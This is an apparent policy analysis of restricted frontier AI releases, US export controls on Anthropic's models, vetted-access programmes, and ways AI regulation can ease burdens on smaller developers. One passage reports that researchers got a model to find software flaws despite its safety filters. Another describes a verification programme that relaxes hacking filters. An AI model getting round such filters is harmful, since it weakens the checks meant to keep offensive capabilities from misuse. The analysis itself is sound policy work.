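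A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that sent risky requests about hacking and biology to an older model.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either form, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

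Officials had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to find software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic replied that many less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the order kept people from using an ability that anyone could get by downloading Kimi. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

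The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls the June order a licence requirement. That seems right, since Anthropic needed the department's permission to supply foreigners. The government had therefore imposed a licence requirement ten days after saying it had no plan for one, though it used export law rather than the executive order.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers instead of the public, at the request of two White House offices. No American AI company had previously received such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The export controls ended on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6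 to the public on 9 July.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. While officials review a model, even the developer's own staff would have limited access to it. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026).

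### How Anthropic and the government chose partners

The 11 launch partners that Anthropic named included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, was the only nonprofit. Most of the 11 were American companies, and more than 40 other organisations joined them, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

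The main barrier was getting Anthropic's permission, not the price. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once those ran out. At those rates, a review that reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 10 million tokens of analysis costs $3,750, which many startups could have paid.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A startup with 10,000 customers can't meet that test, however insecure its product is, but two volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code might. Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply through a separate scheme but announced none for universities or independent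 researchers. It did promise to prioritise "safety testers" in later rounds.

This is a sensible way to choose if the aim is to repair the most important software first. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a startup benefits from repairs to its operating system whether or not it has access to Mythos. In May, Anthropic also told partners that they could share their findings and tools with outsiders, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). But none of the partners had any reason to check the startup's own code. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools, and it had admitted about 200, or at most one in a thousand.

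Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that security companies and researchers were scrambling for it. Such lobbying presumably favours companies that already know someone at Anthropic.

The government's choices were harder to understand. OpenAI didn't name the first GPT-5.6 customers, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* described the officials' selection criteria as unclear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't mind the testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Representative Trahan complained that political appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or process. A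 critic of the Mythos decisions, quoted by Hiru News, said that "no one knows how these companies are picked". A startup officials left out couldn't know what to change before asking again.

Ordinary customers also fared worse during the June freeze. Some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine, while everyone else lost Fable. The damage was probably small, because few startups could have built a product on Fable in the three days it had been available. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would do much more damage.

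### Checking who the user is

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published after the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. A large company may already know its employees' nationalities. A startup that sells an app to the public would have to start collecting this information from its users, and some would leave rather than upload a passport.

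Better identity checks could also make the next order's effects more unequal. In June, American customers lost access along with foreigners because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart, so American companies had a reason to want the order lifted quickly. If Anthropic had been able to tell, a university group with four American and four foreign members would have lost access for half its members, and far fewer voters would have complained. In *AI #173*, written during the freeze, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worried that export controls would lead to identity checks on AI users generally.

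### Ways in since October

On 6 October, Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. The programme relaxes the hacking filters for people whose legitimate security work is blocked by those filters. Ordinary code review doesn't require joining the programme.

| Applicant | Defense Access, for example to analyse malware and confirm flaws | Red Team Access, for example to simulate attacks and write exploits |
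|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher or open-source maintainer | Can apply with photo ID | Cannot apply |
| University | Can apply as an organisation | Can apply, but needs evidence of a security programme and a testing team |
| Small security-testing firm | Can apply with its business registration | Needs a recent public credit for finding a flaw or similar proof; otherwise a year's registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work |

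The first tier has fairly light requirements. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven. By comparison, the government can take 90 days to decide on a chip export licence. Anthropic lists no nationality condition and accepts passports and national identity cards, so foreign researchers seem to be eligible. This is probably a recent change, because in September *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, described access as limited to US organisations.

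The second tier would be difficult for many universities. It requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic, but doctoral students often work on their own laptops. Anthropic's categories are testing firms, company teams and government teams, and a professor who studies hacking doesn't fit any of them well. Anthropic aims to answer these applications in two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. A third tier, for tests of systems such as power grids, took in the existing Glasswing members. Anthropic reviews new applicants for that tier with the US government.

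Approval covers only a company's own security work, so a startup needs separate approval for each product or service it offers customers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. It has offered Mythos 5 in its own product, Claude Security, since August, so a startup that wants to use the model in a competing product needs permission from its competitor.

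OpenAI runs a similar programme with separate applications for individuals, enterprises and governments. Individuals need to verify their identity and use hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in. OpenAI accepts at least some individuals. George Liu had already enrolled in its programme when he described applying to Anthropic's in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. His case doesn't show how many similar applicants the companies reject.

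These programmes deal with hacking. Anthropic's cyber programme is no use to a researcher who wants to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because the biology filters stay on in every tier. Anthropic and the US government run a separate programme for life scientists.

### A licensing system or a short delay

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the June order against Anthropic works as a threat, so that no company can safely refuse a later request. He admits that another administration might have acted against Mythos too, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal process. An administration could, for instance, give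 its own party a new model before an election and keep it from the other. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Bharath Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The tests are classified, so a developer can only find out whether its model counts by approaching the government. Officials also help choose the early partners, so a developer that stays away may lose customers to one that takes part. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the scheme after what happened to Anthropic.

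The White House denies that it approves models. After reports that it had given OpenAI a "green light", an official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' July article *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) defends the company's own limited release as a "window of time" in which defenders could repair software before similar models became widely available.

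If Conner is right, officials will hold back each strong new model, and small users will get it last every time. A startup that officials dislike might never become a trusted partner and would have nowhere to appeal. If the defenders are right, the restrictions on each ability should end once the repairs are done or rival models have caught up. Small users would lose some weeks or months of access but get safer software.

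The Mythos release fits the defenders' account fairly well. Anthropic chose partners by the importance of their software and released Fable nine weeks after announcing Mythos. Individuals could apply for Mythos itself after six months. A wait that long does hold back an independent researcher, but it gave partners time to repair a good deal.

Giving cyber defenders a head start doesn't explain the GPT-5.6 preview well. The preview lasted 13 days, and Anthropic had already said that the slow part was checking and repairing flaws, not finding them, so nobody could have fixed much in that time. The preview looks more like a government test, which OpenAI said was part of its purpose. OpenAI also complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this sort of process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders.

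It is harder to tell whether access has returned to normal since August. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone on 1 September, the day it announced the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This suggests that it has, but the new framework has the government examine models before release, so officials could have delayed Fable 5.1 by a month without customers noticing. The government hasn't published the dates on which companies submitted models, the changes officials asked for or the names of the partners, all of which would help considerably in working out whether such delays occur.

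A better test of Conner's account may come soon. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between now and next summer. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, keeping it from small defenders no longer protects anyone. If officials still insist on choosing who may use it, Conner's account will look much stronger.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

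A small developer can avoid all these permissions by using an open-weight model. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, and no company checks the user's passport. The August framework excludes open models and doesn't restrict them after release. During the June freeze, developers could use DeepSeek's V4, which cost four cents per task on a widely used set of tests, according to thezvi. They could also use Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect.

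Fable and GPT-5.5 did best on a set of engineering puzzles that thezvi describes, ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open model. How much this gap matters depends on the length of the wait for access. If open models are about four months behind, as Townhall estimates, it makes little sense to rebuild a product around one because of a 13-day preview. But a researcher whom Anthropic kept waiting six months for Mythos might have found an open model of similar ability first.

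Running a large open model also takes hardware. A model with 670 billion parameters needs 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, slightly more than eight H100s have combined. A developer who compressed the model to fit could rent the eight for about $16,000 a month at October's price. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four chips and had no cloud budget. Paying a hosting company per request is much cheaper for light use, but the developer depends on a supplier again.

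The open models closest to the American frontier come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A startup that sells to hospitals or defence contractors may not be able to use them as a substitute, because some customers won't accept them. Nolan reports a related worry among companies that make open models. Leaving open models out of the framework spares them a review and could help them catch up, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

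Open weights have an advantage over restricted access for safety researchers, who can examine the model's internals and retrain it as they like. But an independent group that wants to check Anthropic's safety claims about Mythos has to test Mythos itself.

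## Rules that reduce the burden on smaller developers, and what they give up

Legislators who want to regulate the leading companies without hurting smaller ones can either exempt small developers or make the rules cheaper to obey. Exemptions save small developers more money, but officials then learn less about what those developers build.

### Sales or spending

Whether the heavily funded startup described earlier counts as small depends on whether legislators measure compute, spending or revenue. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spent $2 billion on AI in three years, including $1.2 billion in the past year, but has had only $10 million in revenue.

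A revenue test treats a developer as small if its sales are low. Appenzeller and Perault favour such tests because a company with large sales can pay for lawyers and auditors. They think the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal would cover too many startups, and they prefer figures such as the $100 billion in a Texas proposal or the $550 billion in a congressional bill on online markets. That bill counted a company's market value as well as its sales. A $100 billion threshold would mostly cover long-established technology giants, and would exempt even a hypothetical leading company with $15 billion in yearly revenue.

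Under a spending test, the startup counts as a large developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a sample rule that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year.

The next table compares the startup with the leading company and the bank from the earlier example, which has $10 billion in revenue. In this hypothetical comparison, all three have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the bank has spent $400 million on AI over three years but sells no AI.

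| Test for the heavier duties | Startup | Leading company | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Yearly revenue above $100 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly AI spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Three-year revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Yearly AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

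The spending test seems better if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, since a model can be dangerous before it has any customers. The startup could also afford to comply, since full compliance would cost 0.6% of what it spent last year, at the $7 million a year assumed earlier.

Revenue is also easier to keep low on purpose than spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, a $45 million contract would move this startup into the middle tier. If the customer instead bought $45 million of the startup's shares and received the model on favorable terms, the startup would have the same money but probably no new revenue. A developer has to spend money on chips and staff, although an investor could supply the chips for free.

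The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending can penalize safety work, because the U.S. House text counts money spent on security and evaluation as well as on training. A company with $60 million in revenue and $990 million in other AI spending would become a large developer by spending $10 million on safety tests. Excluding safety work from the total would remove that penalty but give companies a reason to label ordinary work as safety.

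Dollar thresholds also loosen as computing gets cheaper. If prices fall 30% a year, $1 billion buys about twice as much computing after two years, so a developer can do more before the rule covers it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. A startup could therefore plan without worrying that officials would lower a threshold to include it. But if dangerous models became cheap to build, only Congress could extend the rules to their developers.

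### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would change both who has to follow the rules and what the rules cover, regulating the AI company rather than each model. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change so quickly that American regulators mostly supervise the bank itself. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. An AI developer can also cause harm without releasing anything, for example by letting a spy steal a training method or failing to vet an employee who sabotages its security.

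Under their approach, a covered company might regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found and how it had looked for them. It would also report major decisions likely to make its systems much more capable. Nobody would have to decide whether a fine-tuned version was a new model.

This approach would help downstream modifiers considerably. A startup that adapts an open-weight model would only need to know its own budget, not how much compute the original developer had used. The approach would also cover a leading company's models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

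A founder might try to escape a company-based rule by splitting the company. Suppose the startup divides its $1.2 billion of yearly spending equally among three companies. Each spends $400 million, below a $1 billion threshold, but a rule that counts affiliates together would still cover them. The revenue test in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies in this way, whether control is direct or indirect. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to deal with such splits. They also think so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

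The FRONTIER Act is less clear because it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control. If the founder personally owned all three companies, a lawyer could claim that they weren't affiliates. A court might well reject that reading, but Congress could prevent the dispute by copying New York's definition.

Counting affiliates also means a small lab can lose its exemption when a large company buys it. If the bank bought a 20-person lab that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the lab would become a large developer in New York. That seems fair, since the bank can pay for compliance.

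Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on using or possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They are also wary of basing a rule's coverage directly on dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

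### Exemptions for research

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1426. Exceptions* (2026). It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in the state. California has no broad exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

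The New York exemption makes very little difference to universities at present, because almost none could afford a training run above the Act's threshold. Independent researchers and nonprofit labs get no exemption, but they can't afford such a run either.

The exemption could matter more if someone other than the university paid for the training run. For example, a company that has never trained a frontier model could give a New York university $190 million for a research run, then take over the finished model and sell it. The university would be exempt, and the company wouldn't be a frontier developer because it didn't train the model. An early State Senate version of the bill would have closed this gap by making whoever received full rights to a model responsible for it, but the current definitions and exceptions contain no such clause. Officials could still argue that a run paid for by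 a company wasn't academic research, or that the company and the university had acted together.

New York also dropped distilled models from the final Act, according to MultiState. This spares startups that make small, cheap models, but some of those models may have a large model's dangerous abilities.

The EU's AI Act has two research exemptions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. The other covers research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, points out that the first exemption doesn't cover everything a company does with a model internally.

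A university can lose the exemption when it shares its model. The Act applies when someone supplies a model in Europe in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Licensing the university group's 10^23 FLOP model to a spin-off company would presumably count as commercial supply, while sending the weights to another laboratory for an experiment probably wouldn't. Posting the weights online is a less clear case, because companies as well as scientists can download them.

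*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* warns that the unclear boundary between scientific and commercial work creates uncertainty and room for misuse. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act applies to research far more often than researchers realise. Both problems could exist at once, since a company might claim an exemption it doesn't qualify for and a cautious university might not use one that covers its work.

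A released research model may also have nobody responsible for documenting it. This can happen if the university is exempt and a startup modifies the model with less than a third of the compute used to train the original, because the startup then doesn't become the model's provider. Universities could reduce this problem by recording their training data from the start, before the students who collected it leave.

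### Lower fees

New York charges only large frontier developers for running its AI office. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If ten companies split a $10 million yearly cost equally, a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would pay $1 million, the same as the leading company. If shares were proportional to revenue, the smaller company would pay a thirtieth as much as the leading company.

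American drug and nuclear regulators also reduce or waive fees for small businesses. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. It waives the fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market. Counting affiliates keeps a large drug company from getting the waiver by applying through a small subsidiary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits small businesses' yearly fees for radioactive-material licences to a few thousand dollars.

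An AI licensing office could copy either arrangement and recover the money from large applicants or taxpayers. Fee waivers don't reduce safety, but they don't shorten the wait, which burdened scientists who study restricted drugs far more than the fee did. A startup that spends $1 million a month would spend $5 million during a five-month wait, more than the full drug application fee.

### Europe's lighter paperwork

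The EU changed its AI Act in July 2026 to make compliance cheaper for smaller firms. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the burden had been heavier than expected, partly because technical standards were late. Much of the relief applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could set up a simplified quality management system. Now all small and medium-sized enterprises can, meaning firms with up to 249 employees that also meet a financial limit. A startup with 12 employees will therefore save some of the €193,000 to €330,000 that CEPS estimated it costs to set up a full system.

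The EU also created a category for somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) by ACT, a trade group that had lobbied for relief. Small mid-caps can now use simplified technical documents, and the outside bodies that certify products must accept them. Without that requirement, a certifier could still insist on the full version.

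Smaller firms also get priority in the EU's regulatory sandbox, where they can test a system under officials' supervision. Firms of every size must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

Under the new category, a firm no longer loses all its help as soon as it outgrows the old size limit. The next jump in costs now comes at 750 employees, and some firms may stop growing there, as some French firms do at 49. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the underlying obligations haven't changed.

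Lighter paperwork could reduce safety somewhat, because a shorter document gives an inspector less chance of noticing a mistake. The number of employees is also a poor guide to the harm a product can do, since a 12-person startup could sell hiring software that rejects a million applicants.

The changes help the startup with a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model and $5 million in sales much less, because it has to meet the duties for models with systemic risk. For a small firm that breaks the high-risk rules, the usual maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A firm with €5 million in turnover would therefore face a maximum of €150,000 under those rules, but could owe €15 million under the rules for general-purpose models.

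### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose passing some rules now but having them take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They think AI will increasingly be able to test models, watch for security incidents and write the required reports. Their proposal would limit compliance costs for every developer, whereas a compute or revenue threshold only determines which developers have to pay them.

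O'Keefe and Frazier's example, in which all the numbers are illustrative, is a law against exporting the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that made it at least 50% more likely, or 50% cheaper, for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every covered firm on fair terms and summarise its findings for a person to review. It could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

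At $10,000, the test would cost 0.1% as much as a $10 million training run and a fiftieth as much as the round of tests assumed earlier. Even the university group could afford the test, although the law wouldn't apply to the group.

Even when a test has a 1% error rate, many of the models it flags can be safe. Suppose developers test 1,000 models and ten are dangerous. The test would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten more, so about half the developers it stopped would have safe models. A large company could pay experts to check the result, but a startup might have to give up its release.

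Officials would also struggle to show that the test was good enough. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, they would need to try it on about 300 such models without a miss. Nobody is likely to have 300 different models known to help people make pathogens, so the law might never take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that these triggers could be hard to design, and that rules could start too late if models develop dangerous abilities before the tools to test for them exist. They also warn that someone could misuse the test by training a model to score as dangerous as possible.

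They argue that passing the law early would encourage companies to build the test, because those companies would know they would have customers. That may be true of independent firms, but the leading AI companies are probably best placed to build the test, and any that didn't want the law to take effect would have a reason to delay building it.

Some duties will stay expensive even with AI tools. AI can't physically guard a data centre, replace a test that requires human participants, or shorten a compulsory waiting period. Using AI for compliance therefore suits reporting and testing better than licences that make developers wait. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest subsidising smaller labs' use of the tools and inspecting firms less often if they use an approved tool properly.

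### Finding an auditor

Rules that cost little to follow can still delay a newcomer if they require an auditor and all the auditors are busy. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that becomes a large developer after the law's first year has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These conditions exclude incompetent and compromised auditors, but also many firms that might otherwise offer audits. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which will increase demand for auditors.

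Suppose ten companies need a yearly audit and qualified firms can do only eight. The auditors would probably keep their existing clients, so the two companies left out would most likely be ones that had just become large enough to need an audit. The bill's penalties can reach $1 million a day, so a company that found an auditor 30 days late might owe up to $30 million. Officials could avoid punishing newcomers for a shortage by extending the deadline for any company that could show it had tried to find an auditor. The bill already delays the duty to use a separate verification organisation until one has room for the work.

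The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have required every large developer to hire a licensed verification organisation. The July bill requires this only of very large ones. A company with $1 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years could therefore pass its yearly audit with a weak safety framework. The ordinary auditor doesn't judge the framework itself.

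The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's watchdog agency, would report every year on the market for verification organisations. Rep. Trahan's office says the report would also recommend ways to keep them independent of the AI industry. Congress could learn of a shortage from the report, but only the Under Secretary could license more organisations. The Under Secretary's office would be new and would have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many other tasks for the office, including reviewing incident reports, so licensing could be slow.

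### Public computing power

Governments can also give smaller developers computing power, which exemptions do not provide. California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and New York supports Empire AI. The federal government began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, offering researchers time on computers from public agencies and companies.

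Giving 1,000 research groups eight H100s each for a year would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $192 million at October's rental price. A single 10^26 FLOP run by one company takes almost exactly as many chip-hours. Each group would have twice as many chips as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey could use, but would still need almost a year to reach 10^23 FLOP.

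In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. If the government spent all of it renting H100s at October's price, it could keep about 18,000 running, or a little over 0.1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This would be enough for many safety experiments but not for universities to compete with the leading companies.

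Public computing doesn't weaken any safety rule, except in New York, which has an exemption for Empire AI. But officials have to choose who gets time on the machines, and researchers must apply and wait, much as they would for a licence. Companies might also try to get cheap access to chips by sponsoring a professor's project. Requiring users to publish their results would discourage this, although a group studying how models could help make pathogens would need an exception.
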